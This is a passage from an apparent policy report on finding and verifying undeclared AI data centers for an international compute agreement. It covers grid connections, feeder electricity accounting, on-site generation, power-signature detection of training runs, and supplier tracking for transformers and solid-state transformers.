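Developers apply for a grid connection years before a site opens. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 report from the market research firm Cleanview, puts the wait for a connection in northern Virginia at up to seven years. But applications overstate what developers will build. By November 2025, large customers in Texas had requested about 226 GW from the grid operator, ERCOT, nearly four times the total at the end of 2024. Developers often pursue several projects and intend to build only one, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of earlier Cleanview research.

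A utility can filter out many speculative requests by making developers pay for the capacity they request. Since 2025, Ohio Power has required data centers to pay for at least 85% of that capacity over 12 years. Its pipeline of requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). A request is much better evidence of a real site when the developer has paid for it.

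The equipment order is the next record. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that promise power for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because they can't get main transformers and high-voltage breakers any sooner. A campus needs only a handful of main transformers, and fewer companies make them than make distribution transformers, so a monitor could match each unit to a connection.

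A finished substation is visible from above. In the United States, it is usually an open, gray lot with steel frames, transformers and metal bars that carry the current, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An analyst can estimate its capacity by comparing it with a substation whose capacity is public. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had said that one new substation had a capacity of 150 MW. A third substation on the site looked about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW. This matched the second 150 MW that the utility had announced for the site.

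Satellite images don't show the substation if it is inside a building, as it may be in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The Federation also considers the images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. They work better when someone already knows where to look, so they are most useful together with the utility's files. If a government owns the utility and wants to hide a data center, foreign inspectors may get only the images and whatever the transformer makers report.

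A site's grid connection can also be much smaller than its load. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a Texas data center that builds its own generation can accept a cap on what it draws from the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW load that never draws more than 100 MW from the grid. Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas, which would hold about 1 GW of computing, has agreements for 525.5 MW at its connection and has applied for an air permit for up to 933 MW of gas generation. A monitor would find both sites from their connections but would underestimate their size, the first by a factor of ten.

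### Sites that take medium voltage from the utility

A smaller site may not need its own high-voltage substation, because utilities also deliver power over feeders, the medium-voltage lines that leave a local distribution substation. The utility owns that substation's large transformer, which may have served the neighborhood for decades. The data center's owner buys only switchgear and distribution transformers.

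The capacity of a three-phase feeder is √3 × voltage × current. Many feeders use cable connectors and switches rated at 600 amperes. At 12.47 kV, a common voltage in the United States, such a feeder can carry √3 × 12,470 × 600, or about 13 MVA. At 34.5 kV it can carry about 36 MVA. The table converts these capacities into megawatts, at a power factor of 0.95, and into H100 chips, at 1.2 kW each. The 1.2 kW figure follows from Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 6 MW for 5,000 chips.

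| Feeder voltage | Capacity at 600 amperes | Usable power | Fully loaded 3 MVA transformers | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.16 kV | 4.3 MVA | 4.1 MW | 1 | 3,400 |
| 12.47 kV | 13.0 MVA | 12.3 MW | 4 | 10,300 |
| 24.9 kV | 25.9 MVA | 24.6 MW | 8 | 20,500 |
| 34.5 kV | 35.9 MVA | 34.1 MW | 12 | 28,400 |

These limits assume a feeder that serves nobody else, but most feeders already have customers. Parshall uses data from an Oregon utility whose 559 feeders have a median peak of 6.5 MVA, so a new customer on a typical 12.47 kV feeder might get half the feeder's capacity or less. But a utility can run two feeders to one customer, or build one with heavier equipment. Breakers for this voltage class also come in a 1,200-ampere size, which would double the capacity. No exact size determines when a site needs its own high-voltage transformer, but a site below about 10 MW can often do without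 one, and at 34.5 kV the limit may be three times higher or more.

Sites of this size matter to an AI agreement. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could train a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years, ten times as many operations as the largest covert run Rahman modeled. The chips would draw an average of 32 MW, including cooling, which a single 34.5 kV feeder could just about carry.

The utility would still notice a new customer of this size, because it has to sign a contract, check that its substation has room and perhaps add a transformer there. A distribution substation typically handles 10 to 100 MW, so a 32 MW customer could use up most of a small one. But if the utility orders that transformer, the manufacturer's records will show a utility enlarging a local substation, which also happens when a town grows. The monitor would need the utility's customer files to learn the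 reason. Special rules for large customers may not apply either. The federal rulemaking that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe is about loads above 20 MW, well above what a 600-ampere feeder at 12.47 kV can carry.

Colossus started up before its new 150 MW substation was ready. In July 2024, the Memphis utility's map labeled that substation "future" and showed an existing substation next to the site with a capacity of 8 MW, enough for nearly 7,000 H100s. xAI had its first chips running by early September, mostly on power from gas generators brought in on trailers. An analyst who waited for the new substation to appear would have missed the site's startup.

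### Sites that generate their own power

Gas engines of a few megawatts, and many turbines of a few tens of megawatts, generate at medium voltage, so they can feed a site's medium-voltage switchgear directly, without a transformer to step power down from transmission voltage. A very large campus may still need big transformers, because medium-voltage switchgear is commonly rated only up to about 4,000 amperes, which is 96 MVA at 13.8 kV. Above that, the designer has to divide the plant into separate blocks or raise the voltage to move power around the site.

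Developers now plan to generate a large share of their power on site. In June, Thomas counted 59 US data centers that planned about 90 GW of their own generation, more than a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity. Thomas's October update, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026), reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives Cleanview's later totals as 115 GW planned, 15.8 GW under construction and 4.9 GW operating.

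The construction figures are inconsistent. Four times June's 1.1 GW is 4.4 GW, not 15.8 GW, so Cleanview has probably changed what it counts. The June report also gives about 7.8 GW for plants at data centers where any construction had begun, even if work on the generators had not. BloombergNEF counts more planned capacity, 165 GW of gas plants beside US data centers, but EconoTimes stresses in *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) that this is not a forecast of construction. On any of these counts, most of the plants are still only planned.

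Many of the sites will also have a grid connection. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), about two-thirds of the giant data centers proposed in 2025 would rely on the grid alone, and some of the rest would combine grid and on-site power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028, but they describe most such plants as a bridge until the grid connection is ready. A monitor would eventually see a substation at those sites, perhaps five years after the chips began running. Other sites may never connect to the grid. Meta designed its Ohio campus to stay off the regional grid permanently, and its generators in El Paso will operate disconnected from the grid for at least five years.

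A large gas plant is hard to hide, though. Thomas traced the projects through air permits, company filings and satellite images, and found that the permits often list the model and capacity of each turbine. Images can reveal turbines that the permits don't cover, as at Colossus, where aerial photographs showed 35 turbines by April 2025, while the permits that the Federation of American Scientists describes were for 15. Cleanview also found that one of the country's largest plants of this kind, at the data center company Novva's site in West Jordan, Utah, had begun operating with almost no press coverage.

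A 10 MW site needs only two to four gas engines and could be much less obvious. But engines that turn 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity would burn 25 MW of gas around the clock, and a gas company would meter it. Diesel would avoid the gas meter but would require steady deliveries by tanker truck.

Generator makers' records could partly replace those of large-transformer makers. Caterpillar has a third of the market in the projects that Thomas tracks, and Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, has 14%. The rest comes from suppliers that no list of reporting companies would have included two years ago. Developers have bought refurbished turbines, engines from a company that normally supplies cruise ships, and 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a generator. Some units are also small, such as the 813 generators of 450 kW each planned for Meta's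 El Paso plant, a size that supermarkets and hospitals also buy for backup.

On-site power doesn't reduce the need for medium-voltage equipment. ABB is supplying medium- and low-voltage distribution equipment to VoltaGrid, which builds gas plants for data centers (ABB, 2026). The same order includes 35 synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that steady the voltage when the chips' power draw changes suddenly. Few ordinary buyers need those, so they may be a better sign of a data center than the switchgear. But ABB's customer is VoltaGrid, and ABB says only that the projects are around the world, so a monitor would have to ask VoltaGrid where the equipment went.

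### Electricity accounting on feeders

For sites that use the grid but have no substation of their own, monitoring could track electricity instead of equipment. Parshall's method compares the power entering a feeder at the substation with the total recorded by all the meters along the line, plus a few percent for losses. The two should match. If they don't, someone is taking power without a meter, and extra monitors along the feeder can narrow down where. The United States has around 200,000 feeders, and most already have some kind of monitor in the relay that protects them.

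The smallest target is a site with 16 H100s, the registration limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement. An Nvidia server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW and in practice draws about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kW per chip, so 16 chips draw about 16 kW. Parshall adds 60% for cooling, which brings the load to 26 kW, about as much as 20 average American homes. That is around 1% of the peak load on one phase of a typical feeder.

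Parshall compared real measurements from meters at different levels of the Caltech campus network and found that a 26 kW step was five to seven times the typical background noise. The Caltech meters are more accurate than the relays at most substations, and Parshall found no public relay data to test.

A site with its own meter is easier to find because it runs day and night. An AI cluster's load factor, the ratio of its average load to its peak, is close to 1. Most businesses close in the evening, so their load factor is about 0.5. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States have an average load above 25 kW. Among 796 measured buildings averaging more than 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9, and a national model of the building stock contained almost none. A utility could flag such customers from average load and load factor alone.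 Parshall concludes that the utility would almost always identify a site whose operator doesn't try to disguise it.

If the rate in the measured sample held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to check. This estimate is rough because the sample was not representative and left out buildings averaging between 25 and 50 kW, the range that would include a 16-chip site. The estimate also excludes steady loads that are not buildings, such as pumping stations. An operator could imitate an office's power use by switching the chips off at night, but would then need twice as many chips and sites to do the same work.

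Utilities have used electricity data to find hidden sites before. In British Columbia in the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year. Parshall estimates that this involved about 4,000 sites using 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, installed about 9,000 devices to compare feeder and meter readings, and cut the theft by more than 80%. This method detects power that bypasses the meter, so it would miss an AI operator, who could pay for the electricity. Sacramento's utility searched among its paying customers and gave police lists of those averaging more than 3.8 kW. That led to a lawsuit, although US law protects commercial customers' data less strongly than households' data.

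### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

A hidden cluster is harder to detect when it draws power through someone else's meter. If a factory uses 500 kW, a 26 kW cluster inside it barely changes the readings. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, since a cluster drawing a larger share would attract attention. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips. The monitor can't tell from the meter which sites are hiding them, so inspectors have to visit a random sample.

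The number of visits inspectors need depends on how many hidden sites a training run requires. To complete 10²⁶ operations in two years, an operator would need about 131 sites of 16 chips each. Suppose inspectors visit 5,300 of the 235,000 possible hosts over those two years, or about 2.3%. Finding one site is enough to expose the network, and the chance that they miss all 131 is about 5% (0.977¹³¹).

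| Training run | 16-chip sites | Visits a year | 128-chip sites | Visits a year | 2,048-chip sites | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 | 2 | 8,239 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 | 18 | 1,627 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 | 174 | 181 | 12 | 77 |

The table gives Parshall's results for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. More places can host a smaller site, but the operator also needs more sites. The hardest case for inspectors is a modest run at a few small sites.

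These figures assume that a visit always uncovers the chips and that inspectors know which hosts suit each size of cluster. If a violator puts small clusters into very large hosts, the number of visits needed rises to about 40,000 a year for a run of 10²⁵ operations, which is more than OSHA makes, and to about 6,700 a year for a run of 10²⁶.

Inspectors could visit every industrial site large enough to hide the largest clusters. A cluster of 20,000 chips would need a host that uses at least 150 MW, and Parshall finds only about fifty such sites in the country, mostly refineries, steel mills and chemical complexes. About half of them generate their own power, but they have to report that generation every month, and their output appears in production statistics and emissions reports, so the cluster's 32 MW would be difficult to explain.

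Equipment orders could narrow the search for medium-sized clusters. A cluster of 2,048 chips draws about 3.3 MW, slightly more than one 3 MVA transformer can deliver, and fewer than a thousand American sites could host one. If a tenth of those sites had bought large distribution transformers in recent years, inspectors could start with them. The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, and a factory with spare electrical capacity might not need to buy anything. Orders would not help find 16-chip clusters, which need no medium-voltage equipment.

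Parshall's estimates assume a country where inspectors can trust the readings, so the method is better suited to catching a company than a government. The estimates also exclude off-grid power. Electricity accounting can therefore find many sites too small for their own substation, but it can't find a cluster that runs entirely on its own generators.

### Recognizing training at a known site

Once a monitor has found a site, the site's power use can also help show what the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to distinguish training from inference, the running of finished models for users. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in the same rhythm. During inference, requests start and finish at different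 times, so the power has no single rhythm.

The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a detector that looks for one fixed frequency does not work. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely path of a signal through noisy data and is also used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. Their method recognized at least 96% of simulated training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

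Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one defeated the tracker: varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the tracker still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This method doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from each calculation. In small experiments, the operator needed 93 to 267% more computation to get an equally good model.

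All the power data came from a simulation. The basic model assumes that power supplies and batteries pass the swings through to the meter unchanged, but many AI sites now install equipment to smooth them. Other loads that cycle about once a second can also set off the detector. The detector needs testing on a real data center before anyone relies on the 96% figure.

This method would not help much in finding unknown sites. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, but they take a reading only every 15 minutes or every hour. Kimpson and colleagues' meter would take at least 1,800 readings in 15 minutes. An inspector would have to install a suitable meter at each site, so the method is better suited to checking that a declared data center runs the work its operator has declared.

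### Is the US 69 kV rule a precedent?

The US government has already tried to screen suppliers of grid equipment, with a cutoff close to the one that monitoring by grid connection would use. In May 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13920, *Securing the United States Bulk-Power System*. It prohibited buying, importing, transferring or installing bulk-power equipment in which a foreign country or national had an interest, if the energy secretary found that the deal posed an undue risk. The order defined the bulk-power system to include transmission lines of 69 kV or more but not local distribution. The Department of Energy planned to approve equipment and vendors in advance (*Securing the United States Bulk-Power System from Adversarial Threats*, 2020).

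Very little screening followed the executive order. The department issued only one order under it, in December 2020 (Mayer Brown, *Another One Bites the Dust*, 2021). That order stopped certain utilities from buying a narrow set of Chinese equipment for an undisclosed number of sites that served critical defense facilities. President Biden suspended the executive order on January 20, 2021, and the department revoked its own order on April 20. The emergency behind the executive order was due to expire on May 1. The screening ended too soon to show whether a government can keep track of the suppliers of large transformers, let alone those of smaller equipment.

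The order also stopped at transmission for reasons unrelated to how many companies make the equipment. It was meant to prevent sabotage, and an attack on a transmission substation can cut power to far more people than an attack on a feeder. In the United States, states mostly regulate local distribution, so a federal order would tend to stop at transmission anyway.

The order also did not apply strictly by voltage. Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux* lists the equipment it covered in substations, control rooms and power stations, including protective relays, meters and backup generators, many of which work at medium or low voltage. The order of August 2026 keeps the 69 kV definition but adds batteries and uninterruptible power supplies that support critical infrastructure.

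A clause in the 2026 order is a closer precedent. According to the American Public Power Association, it excludes items that have broader uses beyond the bulk-power system and are unrelated to its security concerns. That resembles the argument for not tracking ordinary transformers and switchgear, since so many other customers buy them. But officials could write the same clause to avoid burdening every factory that buys a breaker, without believing that the records would be useless.

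The new order may also lead to an equipment inventory that a monitor could use. It requires the energy secretary to recommend ways to inventory risky equipment, and in September the department asked for comments on how to treat equipment already installed, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026). The rules are due by December 24, 2026. A full inventory would help locate large transformers that owners bought years before any AI agreement, but it would probably leave out those from countries the department considers safe.

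## Whether new power designs will reduce the number of suppliers

An inventory lists installed equipment, but a monitor also needs to know what owners will buy next. Builders are moving electrical work from construction sites into factories, and designers are preparing to supply server racks with 800-volt direct current. Either change could reduce or increase the number of companies a monitor has to follow.

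### Factory-built power modules

Electricians account for 30 to 40% of the working hours in a data center project. In *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) expect the United States to run short of electricians in 2027. Builders are therefore paying factories to do more of the assembly and wiring.

The simplest product a factory can ship is a single component, such as a transformer. A skid is a group of components on an open frame, already wired together. A module is a skid with walls and a roof, and some modules fit inside a standard shipping container. The largest product is the whole facility block, in which a supplier joins many modules into a complete data center with racks, power and cooling. Vertiv's OneCore, for example, comes in 12.5 MW pods. Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, is using it for 704 MW of computing in Corpus Christi, Texas,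 or about 57 pods.

The more equipment a factory assembles into one product, the easier it is to recognize that the order is for a data center. A hospital could order a 3 MVA transformer or some skids, but only a data center operator would want a hall of empty server racks with liquid cooling. A monitor that tracked only whole blocks would have very few false alarms, but a buyer could avoid detection by ordering the components separately.

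Bontigui and colleagues track more than 61 GW of modular capacity at over 1,000 sites and list more than 80 vendors. They forecast that modular designs will make up over 30% of live capacity by the end of 2028. Their category includes any site with some prefabrication, even if the factory made only the wall panels and electricians wired the power equipment in the usual way. Under the forecast, up to 70% of live capacity would still be in buildings with no prefabrication.

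One argument for monitoring integrators, the companies that assemble power modules, is that they may know the whole site. Before a factory can build a module, engineers must study fault currents and relay settings along the entire path from the utility connection. They then prepare one set of drawings for the factory and another for the installation crew, and most of the commissioning still happens at the site. An integrator's files could therefore link the transformers, switchgear and battery backup to one address, even if several manufacturers supplied them.

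Large modules can also be tracked through trucking permits. In the United States, a truck needs no special permit if its load is at most 102 inches wide and the whole vehicle weighs no more than 80,000 pounds, which leaves about 24 tons for the module. A 500 kW power module from Schneider Electric weighs 25 tons. A truck that exceeds either limit needs a permit from each state along the way, and states may check the bridges on the route if the load is wider than about 16 feet. These permits normally specify a route, so a monitor could use them without any supplier's help. However, a violator could avoid permits by using standard containers that stay within the weight limit.

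The case against relying on integrators is that there are so many of them. Power and cooling modules are the most crowded parts of the market, and a construction contractor can start making them by opening a workshop. Comfort Systems, a mechanical and electrical contractor, has more than 3.5 million square feet of factory space in Texas and North Carolina. The makers of the switchgear it installs may know only the address of its workshop, not that of the data center.

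Large operators often buy the equipment themselves, but the manufacturer doesn't always learn where it will go. AWS designs its own skids, buys the equipment for them, and has an integrator assemble them. Compass has a five-year deal with Siemens for up to 1,500 medium-voltage switchgear skids to use across its campuses. QTS buys equipment before any particular building needs it and keeps it in Kansas, where it has about 7 million square feet of warehouse space.

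Small buyers would be harder to track than large ones. Vertiv, Schneider Electric and Siemens have more demand than they can meet, so they favor big projects and set minimum order sizes. Bontigui and colleagues report that smaller developers increasingly turn to independent integrators. The largest campuses may therefore end up buying from a few well-known suppliers, while a 6 MW site, which is much easier to hide, would buy from one of many independent integrators.

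Factory assembly also reduces the number of people who see the site. A conventional 50 MW hall takes about 600,000 hours of mechanical and electrical work on site, with around 300 workers at the peak. Full use of modules cuts those hours by about 63%. The factory workers who build the modules may never learn where they go. Baker and colleagues count on suppliers' staff as possible whistleblowers, so losing these witnesses could matter more than the better paperwork, especially if the violator is a government that controls it.

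### Why dense racks need direct current

A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 120 kW, and its planned Rubin Ultra rack will draw about 600 kW, according to Lukic in *Advancing Power Distribution in Data Centers Through Solid-State Transformer (SST) Technology*. Supplying 600 kW requires 11,111 amperes at 54 volts (600,000 / 54) and 750 amperes at 800 volts. The current at 800 volts is 14.8 times smaller, so the same conductor would produce about 219 times less heat. In practice, designers will use much thinner copper and accept a smaller reduction in heat.

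Space inside the rack is just as much of a problem. In a 600 kW rack, the power supplies that turn alternating current into 54-volt direct current would fill the entire rack and leave no room for chips. With 800-volt direct current, designers can move that conversion out of the rack. In *New power architectures to reshape data center design* (2026), Bizo of Uptime Institute considers this the main attraction of the change. At first, 415-volt alternating current will supply a conversion cabinet next to the rack, but NVIDIA calculates that 800-volt direct current carries 85% more power through the same size of conductor.

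### What each phase removes

*Inside the 800VDC Revolution* (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026) divides the move to 800-volt direct current into four phases. In the first, operators place a cabinet called a power rack, or sidecar, beside the server racks to convert 415-volt alternating current to 800-volt direct current. Everything upstream stays the same. Google and Meta are starting early by choice, since alternating current can still supply the racks of 2026 and 2027, which draw up to 220 kW.

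The second phase begins when Nvidia ships racks that accept only 800 volts. The power racks contain batteries, so an operator can leave out the central UPS. Google and Meta already work without one. Colocation companies, which rent space to customers with many kinds of hardware, will probably keep theirs for some time.

In the third phase, a large rectifier outside the server hall supplies the whole hall with direct current. Distribution transformers still feed the rectifier. In the fourth phase, a solid-state transformer replaces both the distribution transformers and the rectifier, converting medium voltage directly to 800 volts DC.

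| Phase | Expected start | Medium-voltage switchgear | Distribution transformers | Low-voltage equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power racks | 2026–2027 | Stays | Stay | Stays, with power racks added |
| 2. Racks that need 800 volts | 2027–2028 | Stays | Stay | Some operators drop the central UPS |
| 3. Central rectifier | Late 2028–2029 | Stays | Stay | Servers no longer need 480-volt switchgear |
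| 4. Solid-state transformers | After 2029 | Stays | Servers no longer need them | Central rectifier goes too |

New power designs will still need medium-voltage switchgear because the utility delivers alternating current, and the site has to divide it and isolate faults. Bontigui and colleagues expect this part of the system to become more complex as campuses approach a gigawatt. Tesla's Powercore combines a transformer, an inverter and a solid-state circuit breaker (Łysoń, 2026, *Odszedł z Tesli po 18 latach*). It could replace the breaker in front of a single transformer, but not the switchgear that splits the incoming supply.

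Some distribution transformers remain even in the fourth phase. Chillers, pumps and lighting will still use alternating current, and nobody sells a complete direct-current cooling system. In Schneider Electric's GB200 design, a fifth of the power capacity mainly serves cooling. If that share applied to a 150 MW campus with 60 distribution transformers, about 12 would remain, and 24 solid-state transformers of 5 MW each could replace the other 48, not counting spares.

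The power rack may be more useful to monitor than either kind of transformer. It costs $400,000 to $500,000, about ten times as much as standard rack power equipment, and hardly anyone without dense AI racks would want one. Once Nvidia's racks accept only 800 volts, even a small hidden site that used them would need power racks or some other source of 800-volt direct current. But an open specification by Google, Meta and Microsoft lets buyers combine parts from different companies, and Google chose 400-volt rails, two of which make 800 volts, so that it could use parts from the electric car industry. A violator could assemble a power rack from such parts, though this would be harder than assembling switchgear.

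Direct current also needs different breakers because it never passes through zero, the point at which an arc normally goes out. The breaker has to force the arc out or use semiconductors that stop conducting within microseconds. ABB sells one model for 1,500 volts that solar farms, battery storage and ships use, so a sale of one of these breakers would not necessarily indicate a data center.

For a while, new designs will create records at each site. The US electrical code is due to fully support 800-volt direct current in 2029, though Bontigui and colleagues think the rules may not be complete until 2032 or 2035. Until the code covers it, developers need custom approval for each site. Grid operators also want more information, because software in the power converters will determine how a site responds to a disturbance. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, requires detailed computer models of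 all large loads. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has proposed registering data centers that use at least 1 MW and belong to a group of loads of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kV or above. These records would mostly describe sites that a monitor could already find from their grid connections.

### Battery backup at medium voltage

An operator that removes the central low-voltage UPS can put batteries in the racks or move the UPS upstream to medium voltage. A medium-voltage UPS works at 4.16 to 34.5 kV and protects a large part of the site at once. ABB's HiPerGuard is 98% efficient, and Applied Digital has installed it at its 400 MW campus in North Dakota. ON.energy, another maker, recently received a US patent on its design.

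This kind of UPS could be useful for a monitor to track, since it has fewer makers than ordinary switchgear and few customers need to protect tens of megawatts from a brief power cut. But it makes most sense at a large campus with its own substation, which is already easy to find. Tracking it would help more at a campus that generates its own power and has no grid connection, if the operator wanted a UPS there. A 6 MW site could use batteries in the racks instead.

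### How a solid-state transformer works

A conventional transformer passes power through its core at the grid's frequency of 50 or 60 hertz. A solid-state transformer does the same job in three stages:

1. The input stage uses semiconductor switches to turn medium-voltage alternating current into direct current.
2. The isolation stage turns it back into alternating current, but at 20,000 hertz or more, and sends it through a small transformer that lowers the voltage and keeps the grid electrically separate from the servers.
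3. The output stage produces steady direct current at 800 volts.

Most of the weight savings come from the high frequency, because the flux in the core at 20,000 hertz is 333 times smaller than at 60 hertz for the same voltage and number of turns. The core cannot shrink by that much, because the insulation still takes up room and faster switching heats the core material. Bontigui and colleagues put the reduction at roughly 90%. At these frequencies, designers use ferrite or similar materials instead of grain-oriented steel, so a monitor tracking electrical steel would miss these transformers.

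The switches also let the device regulate its output and send power in either direction, which a conventional transformer can't do by itself. But they need active cooling, and nobody has published reliability data from a data center. Conventional transformers last 30 to 40 years, while the longest-running device comparable to this one has been on a Swiss railway since 2011.

### Who makes them

Three start-ups raised a combined $280 million within a year: Heron Power $140 million, Amperesand $80 million and DG Matrix $60 million (Miller, *Solid State Transformers Could Reshape AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Heron is converting a warehouse in California into a factory (Evertiq, *Heron plans $100M factory for next-gen power electronics in US*, 2026). A fourth start-up, Novos Power, is working on air-cooled units.

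Established electrical companies are joining them. Eaton bought the start-up Resilient Power Systems in August 2025, and ABB has invested in DG Matrix. Siemens is developing a unit with Reinhausen, the maker of tap changers for large transformers, as Fischer (2026) reports in *New Transformer for Data Centers*.

Solar companies also have relevant experience, because solar inverters use similar electronics to turn the panels' direct current into alternating current. Sungrow of China launched a solid-state transformer for AI data centers in July 2026. SolarEdge is testing one under load in a laboratory, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *SolarEdge develops 800 VDC power for AI data centres* (2026). Enphase is building prototypes with new switches that still need to be qualified for production, according to EconoTimes' *Enphase Adds 900 V GaN Switches to AI Data Center Transformer Builds* (2026).

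| Maker | Size of unit | Input voltage | Latest reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG Matrix | 3.2–4.8 MW | Low, with medium to follow | Shipping before certification (May 2026) | Bontigui and colleagues |
| Amperesand | 3.2–4.8 MW | Low, with medium to follow | Aims to deploy 30 MW in 2026 | Bontigui and colleagues |
| Heron Power | 5 MW | Medium | Mass production from late 2027 | Evertiq |
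| Tesla | 7.4 MW | 34.5 kV | First units due in 2027 | Łysoń |
| Eaton | 2 MW | 15 kV class | Data sheet published | Fischer |
| Siemens and Reinhausen | Not announced | Up to 36 kV | No launch date | Fischer |
| Sungrow | 3 MW | Medium | Launched in July 2026 | Fischer |
| China XD Electric | 2.4 MW | Not given | In use in China, according to trade press | Bontigui and colleagues |
| Enphase | Not announced | 15 and 35 kV | Prototypes | EconoTimes |
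| SolarEdge | Not announced | Medium | Laboratory tests | MoveTheNeedle.news |

With Novos, that makes eleven, compared with up to 31 companies that make or import conventional medium-voltage distribution transformers for the American market alone. A monitor would therefore start with a shorter list, but it would probably grow, because companies from two large industries are entering the market and most of them have yet to start mass production. Two of the eleven are Chinese, so a buyer in China would not depend on Western suppliers.

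Few of these products are in regular use. As of May 2026, no maker had completed certification for data center use by UL, the main American product safety tester. DG Matrix hoped to finish by the end of June, but there seems to be no public announcement that it did. Amperesand's 30 MW target would supply a fifth of one 150 MW campus. *US power conversion manufacturers in spotlight* (Colthorpe, 2026) reports that Heron has since won a pilot project with the German utility RWE. In September, *Major Leap for Solid-State Transformers* (Patel, 2026) reported that North Carolina State University and the New York Power Authority had demonstrated a megawatt-class unit, though on a live feeder in a utility's network rather than in a data center.

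China may be further ahead with direct current. Envision Energy announced the first commercial deployment of an integrated 800-volt system at its campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which it plans to expand to 3 GW (Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system*). But an 800-volt system can also use a conventional transformer and a rectifier, so the announcement is not evidence that solid-state transformers are in commercial use.

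Experts differ on timing. In January, Bizo found that manufacturers generally agreed that units for up to 15 kV were close to volume production. Bontigui and colleagues don't expect large-scale use before early 2029, although they say the hyperscale operators are all running pilots and already have contracts with the main manufacturers. Both could be right, since manufacturers can be ready to build a product well before operators trust it to power a gigawatt of servers.

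Makers of solid-state transformers will also sell to customers other than data centers. Bontigui and colleagues forecast a data center market of about $13 billion for these transformers in 2030, at $1.25 million per megawatt, which works out to 10.4 GW. Heron's factory alone could make more than 40 GW a year, so Heron will either sell most of its output to other customers or leave much of the factory idle. Touriño Jacobo (2026) notes in *Startup Heron Power to build 40GW power conversion manufacturing facility in California* that Heron currently markets the product for solar farms and battery storage, but Heron Power's *Built for the grid ahead* lists a separate version for data centers with its own battery backup. If other makers also offer a separate data center version, a monitor could tell from the model number on an order that the transformer is meant for a data center, which isn't possible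 from a conventional transformer's specification.

Nvidia could narrow the choice of suppliers for ordinary buyers. DG Matrix makes the only solid-state transformer in one of Nvidia's reference designs, and a new Nvidia program sets technical requirements for suppliers of battery storage and liquid cooling (Vincent, 2026, *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint*). If Nvidia extended the program to solid-state transformers, most developers would probably buy from its list of approved suppliers. A violator could use any unit that worked, whether or not Nvidia had approved it.

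### Silicon carbide switches

The input stage must withstand thousands of volts, and ordinary silicon switches waste a lot of energy when they turn on and off thousands of times a second at such voltages. Most makers therefore want silicon carbide switches rated at 3,300 volts or more, which are still in limited production. *Solid State Transformers*, a review from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, calls the supply of silicon carbide devices capacity-constrained and internationally concentrated. Silicon carbide is also on the US Department of Energy's list of critical materials.

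The switches in solid-state transformers are a narrower point in the supply chain than electrical steel, which goes into nearly every conventional transformer. Their uses are also more specific, but not limited to data centers. heise online's *Power grids* describes solid-state transformers in electric locomotives, and INL expects electric-vehicle charging stations and microgrids to adopt them soon. Like steelmakers, switch makers would rarely know where the finished transformers go, and the switches, like vacuum interrupters, are small enough to stockpile.

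Several companies already supply silicon carbide devices. DG Matrix buys silicon carbide switches from Infineon, and Amperesand is a customer of Wolfspeed (Wolfspeed, *A New Foundation for Critical Power Conversion*, 2026). Navitas supplied 3,300-volt devices for a 250 kW prototype from the Swiss university EPFL, according to Electronic Design's *Novel Solid-State Transformer Supports 800-V DC Power in AI Data Centers*. China also has its own silicon carbide industry.

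A designer can also avoid 3,300-volt switches by connecting more modules in series, so that each handles less of the voltage. On a 13.8 kV supply, the voltage between one phase and neutral peaks at 13.8 × √2 / √3, or 11.3 kV. If each switch runs at 60% of its rating, a typical safety margin, a 3,300-volt switch handles 1,980 volts, and each phase needs six modules. The table repeats this calculation for other switches and excludes spare modules.

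| Switch rating | Modules per phase at 13.8 kV | Modules per phase at 34.5 kV |
|---|---|---|
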